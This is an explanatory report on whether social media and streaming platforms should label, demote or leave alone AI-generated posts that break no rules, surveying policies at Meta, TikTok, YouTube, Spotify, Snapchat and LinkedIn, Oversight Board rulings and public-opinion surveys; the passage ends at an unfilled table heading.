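# Should platforms label, throttle, or ignore machine-generated posts that break no rules?

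## What a machine-generated post is and what platforms can do with one

Social media platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and Reddit publish what their users upload, and their software chooses which posts each person sees. In late 2022, ChatGPT gave the public a capable text generator. Anyone can now make a fluent paragraph, a realistic photograph or a short video by typing a request, and many people post the results. In June 2025, the nonprofit AI Forensics found AI content in roughly a quarter of the top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of how four large platforms label AI content, reports this finding.

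Platforms take down some machine-generated posts because they are fraudulent or illegal. Most are neither, and people disagree about what to do with those. Some want platforms to label them so that readers know a machine generated them. Some want platforms to "throttle" them, meaning to show them to fewer people, because they compete for attention with what people make themselves. Others think platforms should judge a post by its content and effects, regardless of the tools used to make it.

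### Content and speaker

A machine-generated post is one whose text, image, audio or video comes mainly from an AI system. An AI-assisted post comes from a person who used AI for part of the work, such as editing, translation or captions. There is no agreed test for "mainly." Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, points out that a single video may have AI subtitles, an automatic filter, a corrected voice and a replaced background, or may show a person who does not exist.

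European regulators distinguish standard edits from substantive changes. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues' summary of the rules, cropping, colour adjustment and rescaling are standard edits, but inserting an object or altering a face is not. For text, the European Commission gives spelling and grammar correction as examples of standard editing. An early draft of the EU's code of practice on AI labels also asked publishers to sort their content into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". The law firm Freshfields notes that the drafters dropped this duty from the final version, although the code still offers separate icons for generated and modified content.

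Only nine of the 40 popular platforms surveyed in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) define AI-generated content, and their definitions differ. TikTok's covers any image, video or audio that machine learning has "generated or modified". Pixiv, a site for sharing artwork, counts only work produced entirely or mostly by AI. A selfie with a machine-learning filter is therefore AI-generated under TikTok's definition but not Pixiv's.

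Who is posting is a separate question from how the content was made, since a person can post an AI image and an automated account can repost a person's words. On an automated account, or bot, software sends posts or replies without a person approving each one. An AI persona is an account or artist profile that presents itself through an AI-generated person.

Instagram's labels treat the two questions separately. The platform has long put an "AI info" label on individual posts. In 2026 it added an optional "AI creator" label for whole accounts, which Social Media Today described as a tag for people who regularly make posts with AI tools. It now wants accounts that feature an AI persona to carry an "AI-generated profile" label. Creators who use AI tools but appear as themselves do not need that label, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated'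 Label*.

Four invented but ordinary examples will recur in the sections that follow.

| Example | Where the content comes from | Who speaks | What readers know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weather-alert bot that posts each official storm warning as soon as it appears | Forecasters; software copies their words | Software | The profile identifies the account as automated |
| A post translated by AI: a nurse writes about her ward in Portuguese and publishes it in English | The nurse's thoughts in a machine's English | The nurse | Perhaps nothing about the translation |
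| A labelled AI influencer: a fashion account with a generated woman as its face | An AI system, with people choosing the results | An AI persona that a small agency runs | The account carries an AI label |
| An undisclosed AI persona that poses as a retired teacher and argues about school policy in a forum | A language model | Software | Readers take it for a person |

The weather bot may contain no AI. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), simple rule-based automatic replies are not AI systems, but AI bots that converse on social networks must disclose that they are AI. By contrast, a model chose every English word in the nurse's post, yet most people would call the post hers, so this reference treats it as AI-assisted.

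### What "breaks no rules" means

In this report, a post breaks no rules if it is not fraud, spam, impersonation or illegal content. Platforms already forbid these, whatever tools the poster used.

A post can pass that test and still mislead. During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a Facebook user posted a 23-second video of apparent damage to buildings in Haifa with the caption "Live now". It seems to be the same clip that independent fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, decided that the video did not violate its misinformation policy and left it up (Meta, *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict*, 2025). A user appealed, and the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took the case. "Breaks no rules" means only that a platform has found no breach of its existing rules.

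Those rules change, and once a platform requires a label, leaving it off breaks them. In April 2026 Meta's help pages gave a picture of a person riding a bull as an example that needed no label, because the requirement covered realistic video and audio but not images. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) reported that on 2 December Meta extended the requirement to photorealistic still images, with reduced reach as the penalty. From then on, a photorealistic AI image of a bull-rider broke the rules if it had no label. Cartoons and minor AI edits remain exempt, according to Sunnetci's *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (2026).

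The same post can also break the rules on one platform but not on another. When Rijsbosch and colleagues compared rulebooks in August 2026, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all required creators to disclose realistic AI video. X offered creators a label but did not require it, though it banned some categories of deceptive synthetic media. The fake retired teacher likewise breaks no rule on a forum that doesn't require disclosure. So the question of what platforms should do with machine-generated posts that break no rules includes whether they should write a rule that some of those posts would break.

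### How a feed decides who sees a post

Most large platforms no longer show people only the accounts they follow, newest first. They use a recommender system, which the European Commission describes as selecting or ranking existing content according to users' preferences or activity. In a common design, the software starts by gathering candidate posts from accounts the person follows and from strangers. It discards the ones that the platform has ruled out for recommendation. For each remaining post it predicts how likely this particular person is to do various things, such as like it, reply to it or hide it, then multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results:

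score = (w₁ × chance of a like) + (w₂ × chance of a reply) − (w₃ × chance of hiding it)

Suppose the weights are 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −20 for a hide. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of a hide, so it scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.26. Post B, with chances of 15%, 0.5% and 0.1%, scores 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.18, so the person sees A above B. Real systems use many more predictions, and companies adjust the weights often, but they rank posts the same way. Early reactions affect later predictions, so a post that does well with a few hundred people tends to reach many more.

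That sum does not depend on how the post was made, so a generated video that people watch to the end rises just as a filmed one would unless the platform intervenes. The platform can cut a post's score. Halving A's score to 0.13, for example, drops it below B. The platform can also withdraw a post's recommendation eligibility, the permission to show it to people who do not follow the account. Both are forms of demotion, which means showing a post to fewer people without removing it.

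### The options, and how many platforms use them

A platform has six broad options for a machine-generated post that breaks no other rule. From mildest to most severe, it can do nothing, label the post, let users filter it out, withhold payment, demote it or remove it. The best count of which platforms do what comes from Gao and colleagues. Between April and June 2025, they collected policy pages, help pages and company blogs from their 40 platforms, which ranged from Facebook and YouTube to art sites and programming forums, and coded the relevant passages by hand. They found that 27 platforms described some way of governing AI content. The other 13 did not, so AI posts there fall under the general rules. The survey covers what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. It also counts Facebook, Instagram and Threads separately, although all three belong to Meta and share many of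 its policies.

*Doing nothing* about a post's origin is close to the default. The most common measure in the survey, found at 25 platforms, was a statement that existing rules, such as those on scams and hate speech, also apply to AI content. A platform that ignores a post's origin can still act on it for other reasons. In March 2026 Facebook announced that it would push down posts that duplicate another creator's work or barely edit it, and Tubefilter (2026), which covers the online video business, noted that no part of the policy was solely about AI.

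*Labelling* was the next most common, at 18 platforms. A process label describes how a post was made ("AI-generated"), while a harm label warns that a post could mislead, whatever its origin. Nearly all the labels in the survey are process labels, and 14 platforms had rules on creators applying them, called self-disclosure. The scope of those rules varied with their purpose. OnlyFans and the stock-image library Pixabay wanted all AI content disclosed. Six platforms, including YouTube and TikTok, asked for disclosure only of realistic material that viewers might take for real. DeviantArt, Medium and Pixiv, which host art and writing, were more concerned with authorship and required a label wherever AI had done a significant part of the work, realistic or not.

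Thirteen platforms also applied labels automatically. They mostly relied on provenance data, which is machine-readable information about where a file came from. The main industry standard, Content Credentials (C2PA), attaches a signed record to the file, whereas a watermark is embedded in the image or sound itself. Only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to appeal a mistaken label.

*Filtering* lets readers decide how much machine-generated content they see. Four platforms had or planned such controls. Pixiv's users can hide all AI work from their search results, and Pinterest was about to test a "see fewer" setting, which it has since introduced. A filter catches only posts the platform has already identified as AI-made, so it depends on labelling.

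*Withholding payment* keeps the post up and removes one reason for making it. Six platforms limited what people could earn from AI content, and Medium, Pixiv and Reddit ruled such earnings out. Larger companies have since taken narrower steps. YouTube limited payment for AI rip-offs of other creators' work and X did so for AI deepfakes, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*. (A deepfake, in EU law, is AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles real things and would falsely appear authentic or truthful.)

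*Demotion* solely for being AI-generated was rare in 2025. Medium kept wholly AI-generated articles out of its recommendations, whether or not the writer disclosed the AI use. By August 2026, Snapchat, which was not among the 40, had announced that it would stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its short-video feed.

*Removal* was the policy at two sites in the survey, both of which depend on first-hand human knowledge. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, reasoned that anyone who wanted an AI's answer could get one elsewhere. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, bars people from using chatbots to draft or revise a review, so its rule also covers much AI-assisted writing.

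The order of severity is rough, because withholding payment doesn't affect a hobbyist who earns nothing from posting, while a professional might prefer a modest drop in reach to a loss of income. The survey also found measures outside the list. Fourteen platforms set rules for the output of their own AI tools, usually including automatic labels, and 17 gave users help with AI content, such as labelling tools, feed controls or advice on spotting it.

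EU law requires platforms to file a "statement of reasons" in a public database when they restrict a post. Sekwenz counted about 153 million statements filed under "synthetic media" between September 2023 and April 2026. Roughly 130 million of these recorded removals, 19 million demotions and 1.4 million labels. The category describes the type of content, not the reason for acting, so these figures don't show that platforms mostly delete AI posts for being AI posts. Platforms may have removed some posts because they were scams that happened to use a generated image. Facebook alone filed about 118 million of the statements, and platforms may apply many labels that never enter the database.

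## The case for labelling

A label is the mildest thing a platform can do about a machine-generated post, short of leaving it alone. The post stays up unchanged, and anyone who wants to see it still can, but readers now know that a machine generated it, as the poster already did. Supporters think readers have a right to know this. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, proposed a disclosure rule for AI in political advertisements, arguing that voters "deserve to know" whether the voices and images are authentic. Leibowicz (2024), in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*, quotes that line to sum up the thinking behind labels generally.

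The right matters most for pictures and recordings, because people use them as evidence. Someone who sees a film of a burning street assumes that a street burned and that somebody filmed it. If software generated the film, both assumptions may be false, and viewers may be unable to tell from the film itself. Viewers who know it was generated can still enjoy it, share it or think it makes a fair point. On this view, a label treats viewers better than removal does, because removal stops everyone from deciding for themselves what to make of the film, including people who would have understood it as a joke.

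Uncertainty also makes people doubt genuine material. When Joe Biden announced on X in 2024 that he was ending his campaign, conspiracy theories spread about whether the signature on his letter was real. The next day, a deepfake of him cursing his opponents circulated under a fake PBS NewsHour label. Leibowicz pairs these stories because AI helps people both fake things and dismiss real things as fake. Labels could help readers with both problems, but only if readers had good reason to rely on them.

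Some people who want platforms to act think labelling is too generous to the platforms. Čejková argues in *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* that labels leave the checking to individual users, whose attention and media literacy vary. Her example is a fabricated Czech news report in which an AI-generated version of a well-known cardiologist promoted a miracle cure for blood vessels. Meta eventually removed the video, and a label would have been a poor substitute. But Meta already bans miracle cures, and her objection is weaker for posts that break no rule, where the usual alternative to a label is no action.

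### What the public says it wants

The best evidence on public demand comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults in June 2025. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so nearly every adult has a chance of selection. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 76% thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made a picture, video or text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives.

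Search Engine Journal's *Pew: Most Americans Want AI Labels, Few Trust Detection* reported that only 12% felt confident about detecting AI content. It also reported that 76% wanted such content labelled, which overstates the finding, because Pew had asked how important it was to be able to tell AI content from human work. Labels could meet that wish, but so could a good detection tool or a feed without AI posts.

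Another survey, Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos* (2025), found a much more confident public. In November 2025, 71% of 1,000 US adults said they had at least some confidence in their ability to recognise AI-generated videos. Part of the difference comes from counting, since the 71% includes the 26% who chose "somewhat confident", and only 11% were completely confident. Verasight also asked only about video, while Pew included text and still pictures. But confidence can be misplaced, and people who wrongly believe they can spot a fake need a label at least as much as people who worry that they can't.

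Support for disclosure by companies is higher still. In a survey of 9,869 adults in seven countries, run by the media intelligence firm Meltwater and the pollster YouGov in February and March 2026, 86% said brands should disclose when they use generative AI to create content (Angelo, 2026, *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds*). People may expect less of a neighbour posting a holiday picture. Respondents also gave up nothing by saying yes, so although the surveys show that many people want disclosure, they are weak evidence of what people would accept in return, such as mistaken labels on their own photographs.

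### Label everything machine-made, or only what could mislead?

People who favour labels disagree about which posts should carry them. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, a policy brief from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traced the disagreement to two goals. Process labels serve the goal of informing readers how a post was made or edited, whatever effect it may have. Harm labels serve the goal of stopping posts from misleading people, whatever tools were used to make them.

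The two goals call for labelling different posts. A generated video of an event that never happened would qualify for either label. Digital art made from a text prompt would get a process label but no harm label, and so would a family photo from which an AI tool had erased the strangers in the background. Real footage spliced to change its meaning, known as a "cheapfake", would get only a harm label. Wittenberg and colleagues think a cheapfake may do as much damage as a fully synthetic video.

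They still see several reasons to prefer process labels. Openness about where content comes from may be valuable in itself. Platforms may also find it easier and less contentious to estimate whether a model made something than to decide whether it is true. Because attitudes to fact-checkers are polarised, people may accept a neutral statement about the tools used even if they would reject a verdict on truth. Leibowicz, who works on media integrity at the nonprofit Partnership on AI, notes that this neutrality also appeals to lawmakers because they don't want a few large companies ruling on what is accurate.

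The argument for harm labels is that how a post was made is the wrong thing to measure. David Rand, one of the brief's four writers, told MIT Sloan that much AI content misleads no one and much misleading content involves no AI. The amount of AI in a post is no better a guide. Leibowicz imagines a genuine speech by Biden in which AI has replaced one word with a profanity. The video would be almost entirely authentic but would still misrepresent him.

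Process labels may also have a drawback when the labelled post is true. Wittenberg and colleagues report that survey respondents in five countries said both kinds of label would make them less confident that the events shown had taken place. People may react differently to a label in a feed than they say they would in a survey, which experiments would have to test. If the pattern holds, a process label on an accurate AI-made reconstruction would lead some readers to doubt what it shows.

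Harm labels pose their own difficulty because somebody has to decide what is misleading. That can be the platform, professional fact-checkers or the users. X relies partly on its users through Community Notes, where volunteers write short corrections. A note appears under a post only if enough raters from different political sides find it helpful. Leibowicz regards this as a promising model because it deals with accuracy directly without leaving the decision to the company.

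The choice also affects the wording. The same five-country study tested nine labels against twenty kinds of content. People most consistently associated "AI-generated" and "Generated with an AI tool" with AI-produced content, misleading or not, and "Manipulated" and "Deepfake" with misleading content, whatever the method. A platform that puts "Manipulated" on harmless AI art would give readers the wrong idea, and "AI-generated" on a deceptive video would not warn them enough. Wittenberg and colleagues think a process label should probably not affect how many people see a post, because the post may be harmless or even useful, whereas a platform might reasonably rank a post lower if it has labelled it false.

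Applied to the four running examples, the two rules give these results:

| Example | Process labels | Harm labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weather-alert bot | None on the posts, because forecasters wrote the words | None |
| The nurse's translated post | A label on a strict reading, because a model chose every English word; none if translation counts as assistance | None, unless the translation distorts her meaning |
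| Labelled AI influencer | A label | Probably none, though one might be due if she vouches for a product she cannot have used |
| Fake retired teacher | A label on every post | A label if the rule covers deception about who is speaking; none if it covers only false claims |

A strict process rule burdens the nurse, although she deceives nobody. A harm rule does not, but it applies to the fake teacher only if the platform counts a false identity as a harm, since the opinions about school policy may contain no false statement. The process rule does apply to the fake teacher, but it may fail in practice because whoever runs the account is unlikely to add the label voluntarily. Wittenberg and colleagues expect the same of the most harmful users in general.

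### The altered Biden video

The dispute became practical at Meta because of a video that involved no AI. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip of Biden with his adult granddaughter. In the original footage he places an "I Voted" sticker on her clothing, at her direction, and kisses her cheek. Someone had looped the clip so that he seemed to touch her chest repeatedly, and the caption called him a paedophile. Another user reported the post, Meta left it up, and the case went to the Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind the company but whose broader recommendations do not.

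In *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the clip up. Meta's rule at the time called for removing a manipulated video only if someone had used AI to make it and it showed a person saying words they had not said, and the clip met neither condition. But the Board called the rule incoherent and "inappropriately focused on how content has been created" rather than on the harm it was meant to prevent. It wanted the policy to cover audio, every method of alteration, and things people had not done as well as things they had not said. It also asked Meta to stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule and instead label every identical copy as significantly altered and able to mislead.

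The Board reasoned that misleading video is not always objectionable in itself, that some people alter media for satire, and that removal can restrict expression more than the harm justifies. It thought a label would usually prevent the harm while restricting expression less. In this report's terms, the Board was asking for a harm label.

Meta agreed to the recommendations, and the Oversight Board welcomed the announcement in *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*. From May 2024 the company labelled a wider range of images, video and audio as "Made with AI". Čejková compared versions of the policy and found that in July 2024 Meta moved manipulated media from the list of things it removes to the list of things it labels. Meta quickly renamed the label "AI info" after people who had used AI for minor edits, such as extending the background of a photo, objected that it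 was punitive.

But Meta built a process label at scale. It applied the label when its systems found an industry-standard AI signal in the file or when the person posting disclosed AI use. An ordinary loop like the one in the Biden clip leaves no such signal. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) says the Board recommended labels for "AI-altered media that could mislead", although the Board had asked for labels regardless of method.

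Meta also reported that, over 29 days in October 2024, people saw the label on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook and more than 330 million on Instagram. Users clicked or otherwise acted on it about once for every 15,000 times it appeared. Very few people therefore looked for the explanation behind the label, and "AI info" is not very informative without one. The low rate does not prove that people ignored the label, since they can read the words without clicking.

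### The Board's later decisions

Meta kept a second, stronger label for what it calls high-risk material. One version reads "This content may have been digitally created or altered to seem real". The stronger label is close to the harm label the Board wanted. Most of the Board's later AI cases concern how rarely Meta uses it.

In June 2025 the Oversight Board considered an audio clip that seemed to record two politicians planning to rig an election. A media outlet in Iraqi Kurdistan had posted it less than two weeks before the vote. Meta had put the stronger label on some copies of the clip but not on this one, which about 200,000 people had viewed. Meta told the Board it could automatically identify and label only still images, not video or audio. In *Identify and Label AI-Manipulated Audio and Video At-Scale*, the Board called the inconsistent treatment "incoherent and unjustifiable" and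 required a label. Later that year the Board decided that Meta could leave up an altered protest video connected with Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, but should have added the high-risk label. Meta's systems had queued the video for fact-checkers, who never reached it because of the volume of posts, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*.

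The most far-reaching decision concerned a fake video of damage in Haifa, which Meta had left up without a label. More than 700,000 people viewed it, and six users reported it, but the company did not review it. In March 2026 the Oversight Board ruled that the video should have carried the high-risk label, because it could mislead the public on an important matter at a critical time. The Board also found, in *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, that Meta had only two ways of putting the basic label on a video. The poster could disclose the AI use, or staff could escalate the case to a policy team, which they seldom did. The Board urged Meta to write a separate standard for AI content, use the high-risk label far more often and publish the penalties for failing to disclose. Some members also wanted Meta to reduce the reach of posts with the high-risk label.

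Meta explained its threshold for labelling in a case that the Oversight Board never decided. In November 2025 a Facebook page posted what seemed to be an AI-generated video of Péter Magyar, then Hungary's main opposition leader, ranting about campaign phone calls, and 209 users reported it. Meta said the video deserved no label because it appeared months before the election and looked like comedy, and so was unlikely to create "a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public". The user deleted the post, and the Board dropped the case in May 2026 (Oversight Board, *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*, 2026). The European Fact-Checking Standards Network had already objected to the threshold, arguing for a label whenever there is a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public (EFCSN, 2026).

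These cases suggest that a harm label works only as well as the process for applying it. Meta's test requires a person to judge each video's realism, subject, timing and humour, and the company made that judgement for very few posts. Telling viewers that a sexualised deepfake is fake also does not undo the injury to the person in it, and the Board does not treat labels as enough in every case. In June 2026 it ordered Meta to remove such a video from Instagram, and held that these impersonations are "non-consensual by default" (MLex's *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes of non-public figures, Oversight Board says* (2026)).

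### Why platforms chose realism

Most large platforms decide whether creators should label AI material by asking whether a viewer could take it for a real recording, a test somewhere between process and harm. Meta extended Instagram's version of this rule to still images in December 2026. The rule exempts scenes that are plainly unreal, such as the animated dramas about quarrelling fruit that were popular this year, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. A creator who leaves the label off loses recommendations for that post and can regain them by adding it or asking for a review. Labelled posts remain eligible for recommendation, so the rule penalises concealment, not the use of AI.

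TikTok applies the same test. YouTube's rule, as announced in March 2024, covers realistic material that makes a real person seem to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a scene that never occurred. Creators don't have to disclose AI help with scripts or captions. Of the four platforms, only X makes the label optional.

A realism test has practical advantages over either of the purer rules. Creators can usually tell when they upload a post whether it looks realistic. They don't have to decide whether it is harmful, which few would admit. The platform doesn't have to decide whether the post is true. Cartoons, fantasy art and the small edits that caused the trouble over "Made with AI" need no label, which keeps the number of labels down. Realism is also a rough guide to whether a post will deceive people. Meta told the Board in the Biden case that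 it assumed a video was unlikely to mislead if it showed something impossible, such as a person surfing on the moon.

The match is loose, however. Meta's help pages listed a song with AI vocals, a reel with a realistic AI voiceover and a realistic video of people walking around an outdoor market as content that needed a label, though it is hard to see whom the market video would harm. Among the running examples, the test clearly covers only the AI influencer, who is already open about what she is. The nurse's translation needs no label as written text, but it would need one if she posted it as a video with a synthetic voice reading the English aloud. The fake retired teacher deceives readers more than any of the others, but he writes only text and so has nothing to disclose under a rule about realistic pictures and sound.

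## The case for limiting reach

Supporters of limiting reach point out that attention is limited. Someone who looks at 200 posts a day will not look at 400 just because twice as many exist. If the machine-generated share of those 200 posts grows from 10% to 40%, the number made by people falls from 180 to 120. Accurate labels on every machine-generated post would not prevent this drop, because a label doesn't change a post's place in the feed.

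Making a post used to take time, which limited how much anyone could publish. AI tools have removed most of that limit, and feeds that rank each post separately reward volume. Suppose any post has a 1% chance of taking off. A photographer who posts one picture a day has a 1% chance of a hit each day. An account that posts 100 generated pictures a day has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though its pictures are no better. In TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026), Matt Halprin, YouTube's vice president of trust and safety, says AI helps people make more good videos but also lets them "make lots of videos really quickly that are very similar".

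Supporters add that nobody is owed a recommendation. A recommender system shows each person a tiny share of what exists, so recommending one post always means leaving out others. Demotion is also much milder than removal, because a demoted post stays online and followers can usually still see it. The streaming service Tidal, by contrast, has banned fully AI-generated music and aims to delete 27 million tracks, according to iMusician's *Tidal Bans All Fully AI-Generated Music, Aims to Delete 27M Tracks*.

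The argument works better for established creators than for new ones, because a post that the platform never recommends reaches almost nobody if its author has no followers. Instagram accounts that lose recommendations also find it harder to earn money, according to MediaPost.

The arithmetic about volume would apply equally to a person who uploaded 100 near-identical photographs a day, so it supports limits on mass production more directly than limits on AI. Platforms have adopted several kinds of limit, each with its own justification. Some penalise creators who hide their use of AI, some exclude a whole category of AI content, some target mass production, and some let users decide.

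### Reach as a penalty for hiding AI use

Under Meta's rule of 2 December 2026, Instagram and its video-editing app Edits may warn creators before they publish if an uploaded file contains signals of AI use, according to Sunnetci. If a creator publishes without a label anyway and Meta detects realistic AI content, it can drop the post from the Explore page, suggested Reels (short videos) and recommendations in the main feed. Followers can still see the post, according to EconoTimes.

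Meta then notifies the creator, who can add the label or ask for a review. People who repeatedly leave labels off will face restrictions on their entire profile or Page, according to *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026). These restrictions are probably the rule's main deterrent, because a creator who is caught once can add the label and recover after perhaps a few days of reduced reach.

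The penalty also applies only to unlabelled AI posts that Meta detects, according to EconoTimes. Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the rule well, because its platforms are already full of AI-made fake veterans and faith healers.

Instagram had applied the same approach to identity on 31 August 2026, when it began limiting the reach of accounts that feature an AI-generated person without the "AI-generated profile" label. Owners can check the Account Status page to see whether they have lost eligibility for Reels and Explore, then add the label or appeal. Profiles that add the label voluntarily keep their distribution, according to Net Influencer's *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles*. The label also appears beside any of the account's posts that have no AI notice, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be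 Real* (2026).

A separate rule for identity makes sense because a label on a post may not tell viewers that the person in it isn't real. Someone who sees "AI info" on a video of a doctor might assume that the doctor used an AI editing tool, and still believe that she exists. The *New York Times* found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness figures who promoted supplements or made health claims, according to Net Influencer. In December, Facebook followed Instagram with an "AI-generated Page" tag, and it will limit Pages that regularly feature an AI-generated person without the tag.

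### Reach withheld from a whole category

Other companies withhold recommendations even from people who are open about using AI. On 11 August 2026, the music streaming service Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for artists whose public identity (their name and images) appears to be a photorealistic AI creation. It planned to start showing the badge in mid-September. Spotify said that neither its editors nor its algorithms will recommend these artists by default. Listeners can still search for them, and following AI Personas can bring them into a listener's recommendations.

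The badge depends on the artist's identity, not on how the music was made. A real singer who generates every note with AI could avoid it, while an AI-generated face fronting songs that people wrote and recorded would qualify. Spotify handles production separately through "AI Credits", in which artists describe how they used AI. Its concern about identity follows a case in summer 2025, when an AI project called The Velvet Sundown posed as a human band and gained millions of streams within weeks, some through Spotify's own personalised playlists, as Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) recounts.

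Under a rule that took effect in July 2026, Snapchat does not recommend wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight. Snap says in *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (2026) that it wants people to discover "authentic creativity from real people". Videos enhanced or edited with Snapchat's own AI tools remain eligible for recommendation and carry a notice.

A category rule spares the platform from judging quality and can preserve a feed where people expect to see other people. Snap gives low-quality, repetitive content as a reason for the change, but the rule does not test for quality or repetition. It removes recommendations from an animator who spends a month directing a wholly generated film as well as from someone who generates fifty clips in a morning, but not from someone who films fifty dull clips.

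### The same complaint, with opposite incentives

Instagram and Spotify justified their persona rules in nearly the same words. Instagram said "people don't like seeing a profile that seems human" and then learning that the person is AI-generated, and Spotify said listeners "don't like seeing an artist profile that seems human" and learning the same. Yet Spotify stops recommending labelled personas, while Instagram continues to recommend them.

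The difference affects whether a persona has a reason to be honest. Suppose recommendations bring an account 100,000 views or plays a month, and the platform catches 30% of the accounts that hide what they are. For simplicity, suppose that those it catches lose all their recommendations:

| | Expected monthly audience from recommendations, if honest | If hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram's rule | 100,000, minus anyone the label puts off | 70,000 |
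| Spotify's rule | 0 | 70,000 |

Disclosing is the better strategy under Instagram's rule as long as the label itself drives away fewer than 30,000, but under Spotify's rule hiding is better unless detection is certain. Spotify's badge wording does slightly favor disclosure. A persona that discloses gets "AI Persona" and a note that the artist shared this with Spotify. One that Spotify identifies gets "Likely AI Persona", although the artist can then self-disclose or appeal, as iMusician reports.

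Spotify seems to have expected the problem. It plans to supplement self-disclosure with reviews, starting with artists above a certain audience size, which it says will cover the vast majority of profiles that users visit. A hidden persona may therefore escape review only while it is small and has little to gain. Spotify also hopes personas will disclose as readily as the artists who submit tens of thousands of AI Credits a day, but the comparison is weak because those artists lose no recommendations under the announced policy.

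Spotify has a second aim, which Instagram's rule does not share. It says its programming is focused on "elevating music from authentic artists building careers in music". If that means keeping space for human musicians, recommending a labelled persona would defeat the goal. But if the goal is only to stop people from being fooled, a labelled persona already meets it, and cutting its reach discourages others from labelling theirs.

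### Limits on mass production

YouTube's "inauthentic content" policy targets repetition, mostly by withholding payment. Creators in the YouTube Partner Program earn a share of advertising and subscription revenue, and videos that lose this payment can stay up. On 16 July 2026 YouTube published more detailed guidance on which videos don't qualify for payment. It covers generic or repetitive videos, such as those made from a template, and "off-putting" videos that manipulate emotions, such as staged animal rescues. It also covers AI personas that discuss sensitive subjects such as health, finance and law.

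The history of YouTube's "inauthentic content" policy suggests that it targets repetition rather than AI. When YouTube gave the policy that name in July 2025, replacing "repetitious content", it explained that mass-produced material had always been ineligible for payment. A spokesperson told Tubefilter that the 2026 guidance was "not a new policy" either. Creators can still be paid if they use AI for scripts, editing and production, provided their videos offer something original. The exception is the provision on AI personas, which withholds payment because of who appears to be speaking, however original the video is.

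Withholding payment works on people who make videos for advertising money. It does little about accounts that earn money elsewhere, such as by selling supplements, or that want to influence opinion and don't need to earn anything.

LinkedIn limits the reach of posts it considers "AI slop" rather than deleting them. It often shows these posts only to the author's direct contacts, as Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* reports. Under LinkedIn's definition, a post is "AI slop" if it reads smoothly but "lacks substance" because the author has added no first-hand knowledge or ideas, according to ContentGrip's *LinkedIn says 1M users flagged “AI slop” posts in two weeks*. That definition is narrower than "written by AI". The measures also cover comments that automation tools produce in bulk and replies that merely repeat the original post.

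LinkedIn says its systems correctly identified generic content 94% of the time in early tests. The Decoder objects that nobody outside LinkedIn can check this. The figure also doesn't show how often the systems flag worthwhile posts, which matters most to honest authors.

LinkedIn reports a 40% drop in the visibility of content it identifies as AI slop, according to TechCentral.ie. The drop shows that the demotion reduces reach as designed, but not whether the posts deserved to be demoted or whether members liked what replaced them.

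Facebook's originality rules are not specific to AI. Creators who mainly post unoriginal work, including basic reaction videos and compilations, can lose both recommendations and payment, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defines 'Original' Content, Tests Protection Tools*.

### Reduction the user chooses

A platform can also let each person choose how much AI-generated content to see. In November 2025 TikTok announced a control for this, alongside its existing sliders for topics such as sport and dance. Users can turn the amount up or down, though they can't remove AI content completely. Pinterest's similar setting works by category, such as art or fashion. These controls let people who enjoy AI art keep seeing it while people who dislike it see less.

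Default settings matter a great deal because many people never change them. On TikTok and Pinterest, users who do nothing keep getting whatever the recommender system would have chosen. On Spotify, listeners who do nothing get no AI personas. Both arrangements let users choose, but the same account would probably reach very different audiences under each.

When people flag posts to clean up their own feeds, they may also help to reduce other people's audiences. In July 2026 LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" button to posts, and a million members, about 0.1% of its more than one billion, used it in the first two weeks. ContentGrip reports that LinkedIn presented the button as a way for members to shape what they personally see. But according to SiliconANGLE, the clicks are also one of several signals for the classifiers (software that sorts posts into types) that LinkedIn uses to decide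 which posts to recommend less.

### What each version does to the running examples

The table shows how each kind of limit would apply to the four examples from the first section, on a platform that carries all of them and detects AI content imperfectly.

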